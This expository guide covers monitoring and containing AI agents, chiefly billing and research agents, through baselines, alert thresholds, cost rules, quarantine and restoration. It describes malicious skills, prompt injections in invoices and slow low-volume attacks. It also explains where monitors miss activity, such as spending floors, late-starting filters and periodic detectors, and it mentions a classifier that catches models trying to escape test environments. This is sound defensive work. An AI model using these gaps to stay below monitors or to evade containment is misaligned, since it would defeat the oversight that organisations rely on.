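Replacing a language model can change how every agent that uses it works on the same day. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) compared 2,000 records of a coding agent using three sizes of Meta's Llama model. The largest model spent 26.1% of its steps checking its work, compared with 17.0% for each of the smaller ones. It also spent less time exploring files. Only 40 records came from the largest model, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a change of model could clearly trigger false alarms.

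After an upgrade, each agent may look unusual compared with its own history, but its peer score may stay normal because the class median moves with the agents. The peer score therefore helps the organisation see whether one agent has changed more than the others. However, a malicious update to a skill that the whole class uses could also make every agent look unusual against its own history while the peer scores stay normal.

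AWS recommends comparing anomalies with records of model and configuration changes. This comparison is much more useful if an organisation upgrades only some of its agents at first. For example, an organisation with nine billing agents could upgrade the model in two of them and leave everything else unchanged, including their skills. If only those two begin to check invoices more often, the new model is the likely cause, and the team can build a new baseline before upgrading the rest. Approved addresses and payment limits should stay in force throughout, because a better model gives an agent no reason to pay unknown recipients.

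### A baseline learned from a compromised agent

If an agent is already compromised when monitoring begins, its baseline will include the attack. An organisation that began monitoring its email agents after installing the malicious version of postmark-mcp would have treated the blind copy sent with every message as normal.

Ghantasala and colleagues keep flagged events out of the baseline until someone reviews them, and they exclude confirmed attacks permanently. This prevents a detected attack from being treated as normal, but not an undetected one. An undetected attack could have a lasting effect on TraceAegis, because new records can add relationships between tools but never remove old ones. If an attacker's sequence entered the training records, TraceAegis would keep accepting it until someone rebuilt the baseline from clean data.

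A class baseline can expose one compromised agent among eight healthy ones, but it is much less useful if all nine installed the same malicious skill. Comparing the class with the whole organisation might reveal an address that only those nine agents contact. However, a legitimate address that only one class contacts, such as a bank used by billing agents, would look the same.

The written profile is the best protection because it does not depend on past behaviour. If the attacker's address is not among the six approved for billing, the connection violates the profile even if all nine agents have used that address every day for a year. A research agent has no such list, so the organisation needs a cleaner baseline. Before recording one, it can scan the agent's skills again, replace its credentials, and run it in a sandbox on familiar tasks.

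## Setting thresholds for billing agents and research agents

A baseline can show that a billing agent made 140 payments on a day when its peers made about 50, but someone still has to decide whether that calls for a response. Operators can decide this in advance by setting a threshold, which is the level of a measurement or score that triggers a set response, such as an alert, a request for approval or a block.

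### Fixed limits and statistical thresholds

A fixed limit, such as "no payment above $5,000" or "no payment to a new payee without approval", stays the same until a person changes it. A statistical threshold comes from records of past activity and usually moves as that activity changes. For example, monitoring might raise an alert when an agent makes more payments in an hour than it did in 99% of its past hours.

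Fixed limits suit actions that the organisation can rule out without checking the agent's history, especially if a single breach could do serious harm. They work from the agent's first day, and the payment software can enforce them before any money moves. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating companies' agents, has assessors check a finance agent's delegated authority, its approval thresholds and its segregation of duties, which prevents anyone from both requesting and approving the same payment. The guard in *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) sets limits by type of action, and the agent must ask the user to confirm any risky action that affects sensitive data, persistent state or an external account.

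Statistical thresholds suit activity whose normal level varies and where no particular value is wrong, such as the number of pages a research agent reads. AWS recommends baselines that adapt to normal variation because they raise fewer false alarms than static thresholds. Adaptive baselines work well for the number of pages or payments, but a list of payees shouldn't adapt, because a thief's account could come to look normal.

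Many organisations will need both statistical thresholds and fixed rules. *An AI Security Agent for University ACMIS* (2026) proposes using both to monitor a university's administration system. The statistical threshold triggers an alert when a user generates payment references faster than the 99th percentile for that class of user. The fixed rule flags any payment reversed within 48 hours if the system has already unlocked the services it paid for.

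Fixed limits need careful wording. If a rule identifies payees by name and a supplier's invoice arrives with new bank details, the billing agent can pay the new account without approval, so the rule should identify payees by account number. A limit on each payment doesn't stop a series of smaller ones, so the organisation should also limit the daily total for each payee.

Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) said human-written signatures of known threats have historically worked better than automatic anomaly flags. That is a reason to write down the fixed limits first and use statistics for what those limits can't cover.

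### What a false alarm and a missed attack cost

Suppose a security team is deciding whether to investigate a billing agent's session that looks odd. Let *p* be the probability that the session is compromised, *F* the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a miss.

1. If the team does nothing, it loses *M* when the session is compromised. Its average loss is *p* × *M*.
2. If the team investigates, it wastes *F* when the session is normal. Its average loss is (1 − *p*) × *F*.
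3. Investigating is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *F* is less than *p* × *M*.
4. Rearranging gives the rule: respond when *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general rule, and *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) applies it to security alerts.

To see how it works, take some invented costs. A false alarm costs $200, mostly in staff time. A miss costs $50,000 for a billing agent, which can pay an attacker, and $2,000 for a research agent, whose reports someone would have to redo. The thresholds are:

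- billing: 200 ÷ (200 + 50,000) = 0.4%
- research: 200 ÷ (200 + 2,000) = 9.1%

The team should therefore investigate a billing session even if it is 99% likely to be harmless. Elkan similarly notes that refusing a large credit card transaction can be rational even when it is probably legitimate. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, so Chowdhury and Tanvir's costs of 10 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm also give 9.1%.

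The simple rule assumes that a correct decision costs nothing. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), a paper on detecting irregular heartbeats, gives a more general form:

threshold = (*F* − *N*) ÷ [(*F* − *N*) + (*M* − *R*)]

*N* is the cost of correctly doing nothing, and *R* is the cost of correctly responding. If the $200 is all staff time, the team spends it on real compromises too, so *R* is $200. With *N* at zero, the research threshold rises from 9.1% to 10%, and the billing threshold hardly changes. Delay matters more. If the billing agent has already lost $40,000 by the time the team acts, *R* is $40,200 and the billing threshold rises to 2%, because responding then prevents less of the loss.

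The cost of a miss can also vary by payment. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) handles this by giving each record its own threshold. If a miss costs at most the amount of the payment, the threshold is 40% for a $300 payment and 0.4% for a $50,000 one.

### A new website in two kinds of session

The cost rule sets how probable a compromise must be before we act. We estimate the actual probability from the evidence in a session, and the same evidence can imply very different probabilities for a billing agent and a research agent.

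Suppose, again with invented figures, that one session in 10,000 is compromised and that 90% of compromised sessions contact a website the agent has never used. Among normal sessions, 0.1% of billing sessions and 90% of research sessions also do this. A billing agent might do it because a supplier has moved its invoice portal.

In a million billing sessions, 100 are compromised and 90 of those contact a new website. About 1,000 of the 999,900 normal sessions do the same. If a billing session contacts a new website, the probability that it is compromised is therefore 90 ÷ 1,090, or 8.3%. That is about 20 times the billing threshold, so the team should respond.

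In a million research sessions, 90 compromised sessions and 899,910 normal ones contact a new website. The probability that a session contacting a new website is compromised is therefore 90 ÷ 900,000, or 0.01%, the same as for research sessions overall. Investigating every such session would cost $180 million and prevent $180,000 in losses. Investigating every billing session that contacts a new website would cost $218,000 and could prevent $4.5 million in losses.

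*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes a similar calculation for a small computer network. For two-thirds of its alarms to be true, even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only about one in 100,000 harmless log records. The false-alarm rate usually limits how useful an alarm is, for skill scanners as well as intrusion detectors.

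### A payment attempt reverses the result

A billing agent attempts payments in nearly every session, compromised or not. A research agent has no reason to make any. Suppose 100 out of a million research sessions are compromised, and 20% of those include a payment attempt. Suppose also that one normal session in 100,000 includes one because of a configuration mistake. Then 20 compromised sessions and about 10 normal ones would include a payment attempt.

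| Signal | Class | Normal sessions with it | Compromised sessions with it | Probability of compromise | Threshold | Respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New website | Billing | 0.1% | 90% | 8.3% | 0.4% | Yes |
| New website | Research | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 9.1% | No |
| Payment attempt | Billing | 95% | 95% | 0.01% | 0.4% | No |
| Payment attempt | Research | 0.001% | 20% | 67% | 9.1% | Yes |

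Each threshold applies to a particular signal within a particular class, so it would be misleading to call billing the "strict" class and research the "lenient" one. The fixed limits still apply to every billing payment. If a research agent attempts a payment, its permissions should block it, but the attempt is still good evidence that something is wrong.

At this base rate, the costs in billing justify responding to a signal that is at least 40 times as common in compromised sessions as in normal ones, while the costs in research require one about 1,000 times as common. The new website in the billing session, at an 8.3% probability of compromise, would fall just below the research threshold.

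Research agents may be compromised more often because they read text written by strangers. If one in 1,000 research sessions were compromised, a session with the payment attempt would be even more likely to be compromised. Visiting a new website would still be useless as evidence, because it is equally common in compromised and uncompromised sessions.

### Cloudflare's spending rule

Few companies publish the thresholds they use for agents. Cloudflare, whose AI Gateway passes requests between a company's software and various AI models, is an exception. Lu, Johnson and Kumar, in *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics*, describe a rule about how much each session spends on AI models. An alert follows only if the session's cost meets both of these conditions:

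- it is more than twice the account's own 95th percentile over the past 30 days
- it is above the 99th percentile for the whole organisation

In Cloudflare's own traffic, most sessions cost well under $10, the 95th percentile was $20 and the 99th was $200.

Lu and colleagues argue that absolute thresholds fail because a $500 jump may be normal for a heavy user, while a $50 session is a tenfold change for an agent that always spends $5. Their comparison with the account's own history would flag that $50 session, since it is well above twice the agent's 95th percentile of $5. But $50 is below the $200 floor, so the full rule would raise no alert until the agent spent $200, or 40 times its usual amount.

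The floor makes sense for controlling a budget, because it avoids spending $200 to investigate an extra $45 and keeps alerts to about 1% of sessions at most. But if the $50 session is the first sign that someone has taken over a billing agent, the $200 should be compared with a loss of perhaps $50,000. An organisation could keep both parts of the rule and use the class's 99th percentile as the floor. If that were $12 for billing agents, the $50 session would raise an alert.

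Even then, spending on AI models is a weak sign of theft, because an agent can send a payment key to a stranger in a very cheap session. Cloudflare's alerts don't block anyone, so an administrator has to investigate. The company also offers fixed spending limits for each user, which can block further requests or switch them to a cheaper model. These limits are a better defence than the alerts against a runaway bill.

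### SecureAuth's separate thresholds

SecureAuth's *Anomalies*, the documentation for a monitoring service, describes different alert thresholds for people and agents. One detector measures how far the number of tool calls in an hour is above the median for the same hour of the day over the past 60 days, in units that reflect the usual variation. The threshold is 3.5 units for a person and 5 for an agent, because agents "run hotter". An alert also requires at least 30 calls and a number above the 90th percentile of past values.

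Suppose an account normally makes 40 calls in a given hour, with a median absolute deviation of 6. If SecureAuth scales this the same way as the peer score, one unit is 8.9 calls. A person would trigger an alert at about 71 calls and an agent at about 85, so a burst of 80 would raise an alert only for the person.

This distinction is sensible, but it puts every agent in one class. A billing agent and a research agent would trigger alerts at different numbers of calls because their histories differ. However, the multiplier is 5 for both, even though a missed attack on the billing agent would do more harm.

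SecureAuth uses fixed counts for calls that a policy has already blocked. Ten blocked calls in an hour raise a medium alert, and 25 raise a high one. Another detector looks for a user whose agents have made blocked calls to at least five different tools, which may mean an agent is testing what it can do. These detectors need no baseline because the policy already forbids the calls. A billing team should still set its own counts. One blocked attempt to pay an unknown account may deserve a review, while a research agent could run into five blocked tools during an ordinary task that was misconfigured.

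The detectors run about every 15 minutes, and a billing agent could make several payments in that time. An alert would help to stop later payments, but only a limit in the payment system can stop the first one.

Other vendors treat anomalies only as supporting evidence. The program grith, which checks an agent's calls before they run, adds at most 3 points to a risk score for unusual behaviour. According to its documentation page *Behavioural anomaly*, this is deliberately too little to hold or refuse a call without other evidence, because anomaly detection is prone to false alarms. The anomaly filter also starts only after a session has made 200 calls. A billing agent that made 45 payments in a session, with three calls for each, would finish after 135 calls, so the filter would never start. Contact with an unapproved address therefore needs a fixed limit.

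### One threshold or several

No published experiment seems to have compared class-specific thresholds with a single threshold for AI agents. The nearest evidence comes from *Impact of IT Monoculture on Behavioral End Host Intrusion Detection* (Barman, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2009), which recorded five weeks of network traffic from 350 employees' computers. The study set thresholds using one week's data and applied them to the next week's.

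The threshold that flagged the busiest 1% of a computer's own 15-minute periods was about 50 connections for one computer and about 7,000 for another. The researchers compared a single threshold for all computers, a separate one for each computer, and one for each of eight groups. They tried setting thresholds at the 99th percentile and at a level that balanced missed attacks (weighted 0.4) against false alarms (weighted 0.6).

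| Policy | False alarms a week, 99th percentile | False alarms a week, balanced |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all | 1,594 | 3,536 |
| One for each computer | 892 | 1,194 |
| One for each of eight groups | 482 | 2,328 |

Both alternatives raised fewer false alarms than the single threshold and detected more attacks. When the researchers added simulated attack traffic of just over 100 connections per period, about 70% of computers raised an alarm under the single threshold and over 90% under either alternative. The single threshold missed more because a few heavy users had pushed it too high for everyone else.

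This supports separate thresholds in general, but it is weak evidence for setting them by agent class. Barman and colleagues grouped the computers by how much traffic they produced, not by their users' jobs. They also looked for natural groups and found none. It is unclear whether group thresholds beat individual ones, because the answer depended on the method used to choose the thresholds. Agents in the same class may resemble one another more than office workers do, since they share software and permissions, but somebody would have to measure that.

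A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could run billing and research agents on ordinary tasks, include some attacks, and compare the two approaches at the same number of alerts per day. If the number of alerts differed, one approach could find more attacks just by raising more alerts.

### Rough costs and too few incidents

One objection to the cost rule is that nobody knows the costs. Barman and colleagues asked roughly a dozen IT staff at four companies and a university how to weigh false alarms against missed attacks, and none knew of a standard rule of thumb. A common choice was a threshold near the 99th percentile, which controls the number of false alarms but doesn't account for missed attacks.

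Rough cost estimates are often enough, though, and the organisation needs better ones only when a decision is close. In the billing example, the team should respond to a new website as long as a miss costs more than about $2,200, so the estimate of $50,000 could be more than 20 times too high without changing the decision. For the research agent, a miss would have to cost about $2 million before a new website justified a response.

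A security team has to measure costs consistently. Elkan describes a widely used loan dataset whose cost table is contradictory because it counts the bank's lost profit in one place and leaves it out in another. A security team would make a similar mistake if it counted the staff time spent on false alarms but not the time spent investigating real attacks.

The base rate is harder to estimate, since most organisations have had few compromised agents or none, but the example again leaves a wide margin. Responding to a new website in billing would still be worthwhile if only one session in 225,000 were compromised. The frequency of a signal in normal sessions needs more care, because the same response would stop being worthwhile if new websites appeared in more than about 2.3% of normal billing sessions. The organisation can measure this frequency without having had any incidents. If none of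 3,000 normal sessions contains the signal, its true frequency is probably below 0.1%.

Having few incidents also makes it hard to turn an anomaly score into a probability. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of compromise only if about 80 of every 100 sessions with that score turn out to be compromised. Chowdhury and Tanvir correct their detectors' scores to match observed rates before applying the cost rule. In a simulation, this reduced the total cost of errors by orders of magnitude compared with a fixed cut-off of 0.7 on the uncorrected scores. But they had a large set of labelled attacks, which a billing team will not have, and they measured losses with the same 10-to-1 costs that set the threshold. The result shows how much the rule can save if the costs and probabilities are right.

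Ghantasala and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the threshold according to how many alerts the team can review:

share of activity to flag = alerts the team can review ÷ items scored

If agents produce 2,000 sessions a day and the team can review 10, the threshold is the score that only 0.5% of recent sessions exceeded. This method requires no cost estimates or incident data, but it doesn't show whether the alerts are worth reading. In a test on real login records with a budget of 10 alerts a day, the detector produced 9.5 a day and found seven of the 60 compromised cases, and only 4.6% of its alerts were correct. A simpler detector with the same budget found 12 cases but produced 15.8 alerts a day, so even the workload was hard to predict.

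At the invented costs, an alert with a 4.6% chance of being correct would be worth investigating for a billing agent but not for a research agent. An organisation can therefore start with the number of alerts it can review, record how many are real in each agent class, and use the cost rule to decide which alerts to keep.

### Slow activity below the threshold

An attacker who does a little at a time may never cross an hourly or per-session threshold. Ghantasala and colleagues tested this by adding simulated attacks to their login records. Their anomaly score ranked a burst of failed logins above normal activity 97% of the time, but ranked slow, low-volume access above it 64% of the time, where 50% is chance.

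One remedy is to add up weak signals. In Canale's simulation of a large company, each signal has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and raises the risk score *r* of the account concerned:

new *r* = 1 − (1 − *r*) × (1 − *w*)

Three signals of weight 0.4 in quick succession would raise the score from 0 to 0.4, then 0.64, then 0.78, which is above the alert threshold of 0.7. With false alarms limited to 10 a day, combining signals this way detected 11 to 19 percentage points more attacks than applying rules to each signal separately.

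But Canale's score also halves every six hours. If the same signal came once a day, the score would drop to 0.025 before the second one arrived and would never rise much above 0.42. The method therefore works well for combining several signs on the same day but is poor at detecting one small sign a day for a month. A longer half-life would help, but it would also let harmless oddities add up to false alarms.

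Some detectors require several different kinds of evidence before they confirm an attack. Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026) found in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* that this reduced confirmed false alarms from 33.7 per simulated run to 0.2, although confirmation took longer. But in *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting insider threats, a threshold that required several signals suited two simulated employees who meant harm but was bound to miss a careless one whose only sign was one serious event. For a billing agent, that event could be one message containing the payment key, so such a message should have its own rule that requires no supporting evidence.

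A simple defence against slow theft is to limit totals over longer periods, such as what an agent pays each supplier in a month or how many suppliers' bank details it reads in a week. Statistical monitoring can use longer periods too. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends monitoring each agent's bill as a backstop, because gradual increases may not show up in shorter measurements. A thief who stays under all these totals can still steal something, but the fixed limits cap the amount.

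### More alerts than anyone can read

Separate thresholds for every signal and class could easily produce too many alerts. AWS suggests a warning at two standard deviations from the baseline and a critical alert at three. Suppose an organisation takes five measurements an hour from each of nine billing agents for 10 hours a day, or 450 measurements a day. If these followed a bell curve, about 10 a day would be high enough for a warning even if nothing was wrong, and about one every two days would be high enough for a critical alert. Real activity has more extreme values than a bell curve, so there would probably be more alerts than this.

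In Canale's simulation, detection depended heavily on how many alerts people could read. Simple signatures found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, they found 1%. With a limit of 10, making the company ten times larger halved the share of attacks the pipeline found, so a threshold that works for 20 agents may not work for 200.

*1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026) describes a system at Salesforce that monitors what agents do and raises fewer than 30 alerts a day from 1.8 million prompts. These figures don't show how many attacks the system misses.

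An organisation with too many alerts can drop the signals that are common in normal sessions, such as new websites for research agents. It can also give each class its own share of the reviewers' time, so that a busy day for research agents doesn't delay billing alerts. Reviewers should start with the alert that has the largest expected loss, which is the probability of compromise multiplied by the cost of a miss. In the worked example, this is about $4,100 for the billing agent that contacted a new website and $1,300 for the research agent that attempted a payment, so the billing agent comes first even though the research agent is more likely to be compromised.

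## When suspicious activity justifies quarantine

An organisation that has set a threshold for responding to unusual activity still has to decide how strongly to respond. The strongest response is quarantine, which means keeping the evidence and stopping a skill or agent from acting until someone decides whether to restore it. Quarantine can end a theft in progress, but it can also leave suppliers unpaid when an agent is quarantined only because it handled more work than usual.

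### Anomalies, violations, unauthorised tools and malice

An alert can point to four different problems, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

| Problem | Definition | What establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Activity that departs from the baseline | Records of past activity |
| Policy violation | An action that breaks a written rule | A record of the action, and the rule |
| Unauthorised tool | A skill, agent or service that nobody with the authority to do so has approved for this use | The tool's identity, and the list of approved tools |
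| Malice | Someone's intention to cause harm | Signs of deliberate abuse, such as hidden code that sends a payment key to a stranger |

Any of these can occur without the others. A billing agent that makes 140 payments on the last day of the month is anomalous, but it may be following every rule. An agent that has skipped the approval step since its first day is violating policy, but its own baseline will show nothing unusual. An employee might install an invoice formatter without permission that works perfectly. The malicious version of postmark-mcp was an authorised tool at any company that had approved the package and let it update automatically.

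*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses pairs of programs to show why a tool's behaviour isn't enough to tell whether it is authorised. In one pair, the first program is a Python script that keeps a connection open to Anthropic's API and runs commands on the computer. The second is the same script, with the same pattern of connections and commands, but it contacts PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Only the first is an AI agent, so only the first would need approval at a company that requires it for AI agents.

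Let *β* be everything a monitor can observe about a program's behaviour, and let *ι* be the identity of the software and of the services it contacts. The twins have the same *β* but different *ι*, so a detector that uses only *β* must classify both programs the same way. It either misses the agent or wrongly flags the twin.

Canale and Soulis tested this on 12 simulated agents and nine harmless programs, including three twins. One behavioural rule flagged any program that had a secure outside connection and ran commands. It caught 10 of the agents but also flagged four harmless programs, including all three twins. The researchers' own detector, which also identifies the remote service, found all 12 agents in most runs and flagged no harmless programs. However, they had corrected the detector using some of the same cases, and it missed a further agent that reached its model through an unlisted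 address. The test was also small, so it illustrates the argument but gives only a rough measure of the detector's accuracy.

The verdict on a program depends on the company's policy as well as the remote service the program contacts. A company that had approved Anthropic's API but banned downloads from public package indexes would reach the opposite verdict on the same two programs. Neither verdict would be evidence of malice, and Canale and Soulis expect most people who run unapproved agents to be acting in good faith.

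### A ladder of responses

The possible responses differ in how much work they interrupt:

| Response | What it stops | Evidence needed | Billing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Nothing | Any departure from the baseline | 58 payments on a day when 50 is usual |
| Alert | Nothing | An anomaly that is rare in normal sessions, or a minor violation | One blocked call to an unapproved address |
| Hold the action for approval | One action | The action is hard to reverse and outside the agent's limits | A payment to a new account number |
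| Suspend the skill | Everything the skill does | Records that trace a harmful or forbidden action to the skill | The formatter's script opens the payment key |
| Revoke credentials | Everything that needs the agent's authority | A sign that an outsider has the credentials, or that the agent is misusing them | The payment key appears in an outgoing message |
| Isolate the agent | All of the agent's work | Strong evidence of a compromise with an unknown cause, or one that could spread | Forbidden calls continue after the team suspends the skill |

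Holding an action requires the least evidence that something is wrong, because the action itself is the reason for the hold. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, recommends human approval for payments, emails to outsiders, destructive operations and privilege changes.

Suspending a skill quarantines only that skill. Quarantining an agent requires both stopping its process and revoking its credentials. AWS lists stopping the process without revoking the credentials as a common mistake, because the agent can then restart with the same identity and permissions.

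The team can skip steps on the ladder. If the payment key appears in a message to an outsider, the team should revoke the key immediately, even if the agent has behaved normally until then. Even an extreme anomaly should rarely take the team past the third step on its own, because the team can't tell from it what has gone wrong or which component to stop.

*SoK* describes a useful step between a hold and full isolation, which is to switch the agent to a dry run where it plans actions without carrying them out. A billing agent would keep matching invoices and preparing payments, but a person would release the payments. This suits cases where a compromise is plausible but unproven, since most of the work continues.

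*Beyond Zero* (2026), which describes a security system for large companies, gives an example of evidence building up. An agent with permission to read sales reports tries to open a secret strategy document. It passes the ordinary access check because its identity and certificate are valid, but a second check finds that the document is unrelated to the work of the person who prompted the agent. If the agent's records also showed repeated attempts like this and an effort to send data out, the system might impose stronger containment, removing some or all of the agent's access. Containment may last until the user passes a challenge or until the security team has investigated.

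### One agent or every agent

A malicious skill rarely stays in one place. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, notes that a compromise can spread when someone copies a harmful component, installs it elsewhere or builds it into another workflow. The scope of a quarantine should follow the cause:

| What the evidence shows | What to quarantine |
|---|---|
| The harmful code or instruction is in the skill's files | The skill, on every agent that has it |
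| The skill follows instructions on a web page that has changed | The skill on every agent, and access to the page |
| Two skills are dangerous only together | One of them, on the agents that have both |
| An outsider has stolen one agent's credentials | That agent |
| A prompt injection has misled one agent, and its skills are sound | That agent, and the document that contained the injection |

Searching for the skill's hash finds only exact copies, but an earlier version or a renamed package may contain the same harmful file. The team should also search for the file itself and any address it contacts.

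The cause of suspicious activity is often unknown at first. If a skill is installed on agents that can make payments, it makes sense to suspend it everywhere while someone reads its files. Isolating all nine billing agents on the same evidence would be excessive, because most of their work is unrelated to the skill.

Suspending a skill doesn't undo what it has already done, such as changing the agent's settings, so the team also needs to examine any agent that has run a malicious skill.

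### AWS's containment order

AWS sets out a sequence for containing an agent, which software can start automatically when an anomaly passes a defined severity threshold:

1. **Capture the agent's state.** The software saves a copy of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. **Revoke its credentials.** The software attaches a policy that denies every action to the agent's role, which is the identity that holds its permissions in AWS. It keeps the role so that investigators can examine it.
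3. **Warn dependent workflows.** A broadcast prompts other systems to stop relying on the agent and switch to a fallback. Software that sends invoices to the billing agent might put them in a queue for staff.
4. **Restore the agent only with several people's approval.** This makes it harder for one person in a hurry to restart an agent that is still compromised.

AWS recommends testing the procedure every quarter. That would be a good time to check the second step, because a policy in AWS controls only what the agent can do in AWS. If the agent holds a key issued by the company's bank, the key will keep working until someone cancels it with the bank. An attacker who has copied the key can use it even after the agent has stopped.

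One objection is that the first step leaves the credentials live. If a compromised billing agent sent a payment every ten seconds and copying the evidence took two minutes, twelve more payments would go out before the copy finished.

Other guidance puts containment first. The incident plan in *SoK* has the team isolate the agent, block outgoing traffic and revoke its credentials before copying its state. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which considers hidden compromises that wait for a trigger, also begins by revoking credentials and cutting off outside connections. These steps limit the harm even if nobody yet knows where the compromise is. Investigators then use logs held outside the agent and hashes of its model, prompts, skills and memory.

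AWS orders the steps this way because an agent that suddenly loses access may crash, or retry its tasks and overwrite its working memory. That memory might hold the only copy of a prompt injection's text, and without it the team could restore the agent and have the same attack succeed again.

A team can reduce the conflict between the two aims by first blocking the agent's payments and outgoing traffic with external controls, which leave its memory intact. It can then copy the agent's state before revoking its credentials. For a billing agent, this order is better than AWS's. AWS's order is fine for a research agent with no valuable credentials, because a two-minute delay would do little harm and the evidence may be hard to recover. Storing logs where the agent can't alter them makes the choice easier for both agents, since less of the evidence depends on the copy.

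### What people should check before restoring an agent

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between blocking an event, repairing a component, and repairing everything derived from that component. Suppose a malicious formatter has been replacing suppliers' account numbers. Stopping the next payment blocks one event, and removing the formatter repairs the agent, but the wrong numbers may still be in the supplier ledger, in saved invoices and in the notes of other agents that read them. Any of these could cause another wrong payment. According to the survey, anyone claiming full recovery has to identify what was affected, test whether the bad influence is gone, and disclose what nobody could inspect.

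The people approving a restoration should ask for that account. They should also confirm that the team has replaced every credential the agent held, because anyone who stole a key could still use it after the agent is clean. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends returning network and messaging access in stages, after small trials. For example, a billing agent might spend its first day preparing payments for a person to release.

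There is little research to guide this step. *Agents of Chaos* counted 452 safeguards in the studies it reviewed, of which 14 corrected a compromise and only two dealt with recovery.

Requiring several approvals also lengthens every mistaken quarantine. An organisation could reserve the rule for agents that can do irreversible harm and let one named reviewer restore a suspended skill after a false alarm. It should also choose the approvers in advance. If two of the three people who can restore the billing agent are on holiday, a mistaken quarantine that starts on Friday afternoon may last until the following week.

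### The argument for automatic quarantine

The case for letting software quarantine an agent without waiting for a person rests on four premises:

1. A compromised agent can do serious harm within minutes.
2. People cannot reliably respond that quickly.
3. Software can recognise some compromises accurately enough to act on them.
4. In those cases, a mistaken quarantine costs less than the harm that the quarantine would prevent on average.

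The first premise holds for an agent that can pay strangers, but much less for a research agent that can only read public pages and write notes. The second holds for most organisations at night and at weekends. AWS warns that a manual process can leave a compromised agent running for hours. A company whose bank releases payments the next morning has more time, provided someone reads the alerts before then.

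Only the third premise is in dispute. Lu and colleagues designed Cloudflare's system only to alert an administrator, who has to work out what the activity means. The activity it reports breaks no policy, because a trusted account is doing more of what it is already allowed to do. The cause is sometimes a compromised credential and sometimes a developer who pastes a whole codebase into every prompt and needs advice.

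Other tools send an alert without blocking the agent, for different reasons. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that analyses an agent's logs separately from its work, so that monitoring doesn't slow the agent down. This means it may report a payment only after the money has gone. Canale and Soulis argue that blocking unapproved agents pushes employees towards personal devices and websites that the company cannot see, and that many employees only need to learn that a policy exists. This is a good reason not to block a colleague's writing assistant, but it hardly applies to an agent that is sending out a payment key.

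Lu and colleagues are right about anomalies such as unusual spending, but their argument doesn't apply to actions that a written rule forbids and a billing agent has no legitimate reason to take. For example, if the payment key appears in a message to an unapproved address, the software doesn't need to determine anyone's intent.

Anthropic automatically contains a narrow set of such actions. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

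The best rule for most organisations is therefore to quarantine an agent automatically when it commits a specific, serious violation and delay could cause irreversible harm. For an anomaly alone, software should hold the risky actions and a person should decide what else to do. AWS's trigger, an anomaly above a severity threshold, is too broad for a billing agent, because a busy month-end could set it off.

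### What it costs to stop billing

The fourth premise depends on what the agent does. Stopping a research agent for a few hours delays a report, while stopping a billing agent can lead to late fees, lost early-payment discounts, and suppliers withholding their next delivery.

The worked example in the previous section used a false-alarm cost of $200, which covered only an investigation. If a day without billing costs $3,000, or $10,000 at month-end, the same cost rule raises the probability of compromise that justifies quarantine from 0.4% to 5.7% on an ordinary day and 16.7% at month-end. The billing agent that contacted a new website had an 8.3% chance of being compromised, so quarantine would be justified on the 12th of the month but not on the 31st. Holding its payments for approval would cost much less and make sense on either day.

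A good fallback makes quarantine less disruptive. If staff can release the most urgent payments by hand, the organisation can justify quarantine on weaker evidence.

Automatic quarantine also gives attackers a way to cause disruption. Someone who cannot steal money through a billing agent might still be able to trigger its alarms, since they can easily send it text in an invoice. Repeated false quarantines could do lasting damage if staff began to approve restorations without reading the evidence, or raised the threshold to stop the interruptions.

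The main protection is to quarantine an agent for what it does, not for suspicious text it receives. A prompt injection in an invoice is a reason to set that invoice aside. If the agent obeys the injection and attempts a forbidden payment, the alarm is genuine, even if the sender only wanted to halt the company's billing. The organisation can also cap how many billing agents the software may isolate without a person's approval. The cap would slow the response to an attack on all nine agents, so the software should still be able to hold every payment at once.

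### A billing surge at month-end

On 31 March, a billing agent makes 140 payments, nearly three times its usual daily number but close to the 125 it made at the end of February. All the payments go to accounts the company has paid before, match approved purchase orders and fall within the agent's limits.

The organisation should log this and carry on. The activity is unusual only compared with ordinary days. If three of the 140 payments had gone to new account numbers, the team would have reason to hold those three and let the other 137 through. Quarantine would be justified if the agent had also found a way around the approval step, because nobody could then rely on its limits to contain the damage.

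### One changed bank account

A regular supplier's invoice arrives with new bank details. A statistical monitor does not flag it, because the amount and the agent's number of payments are both normal. This may still be the more dangerous of the two billing cases, because a single payment to a thief can cost more than a month of false alarms.

The payment should wait until someone has called the supplier on a number the company already had, since a number printed on the invoice could belong to a thief. The agent can keep working meanwhile, because nothing suggests it has done anything wrong, and suppliers do change banks.

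If the supplier confirms the change, a person updates the record and releases the payment. If the supplier knows nothing about it, the team has to find out where the new number came from. If it is in the original invoice, the fraud began outside the agent, and the company should stop trusting that sender. If the original has the correct number and the formatted copy has the new one, the formatter is the likely cause, and the team should suspend it on every agent and check all the invoices it has handled.

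### A research agent that downloads malware to study it

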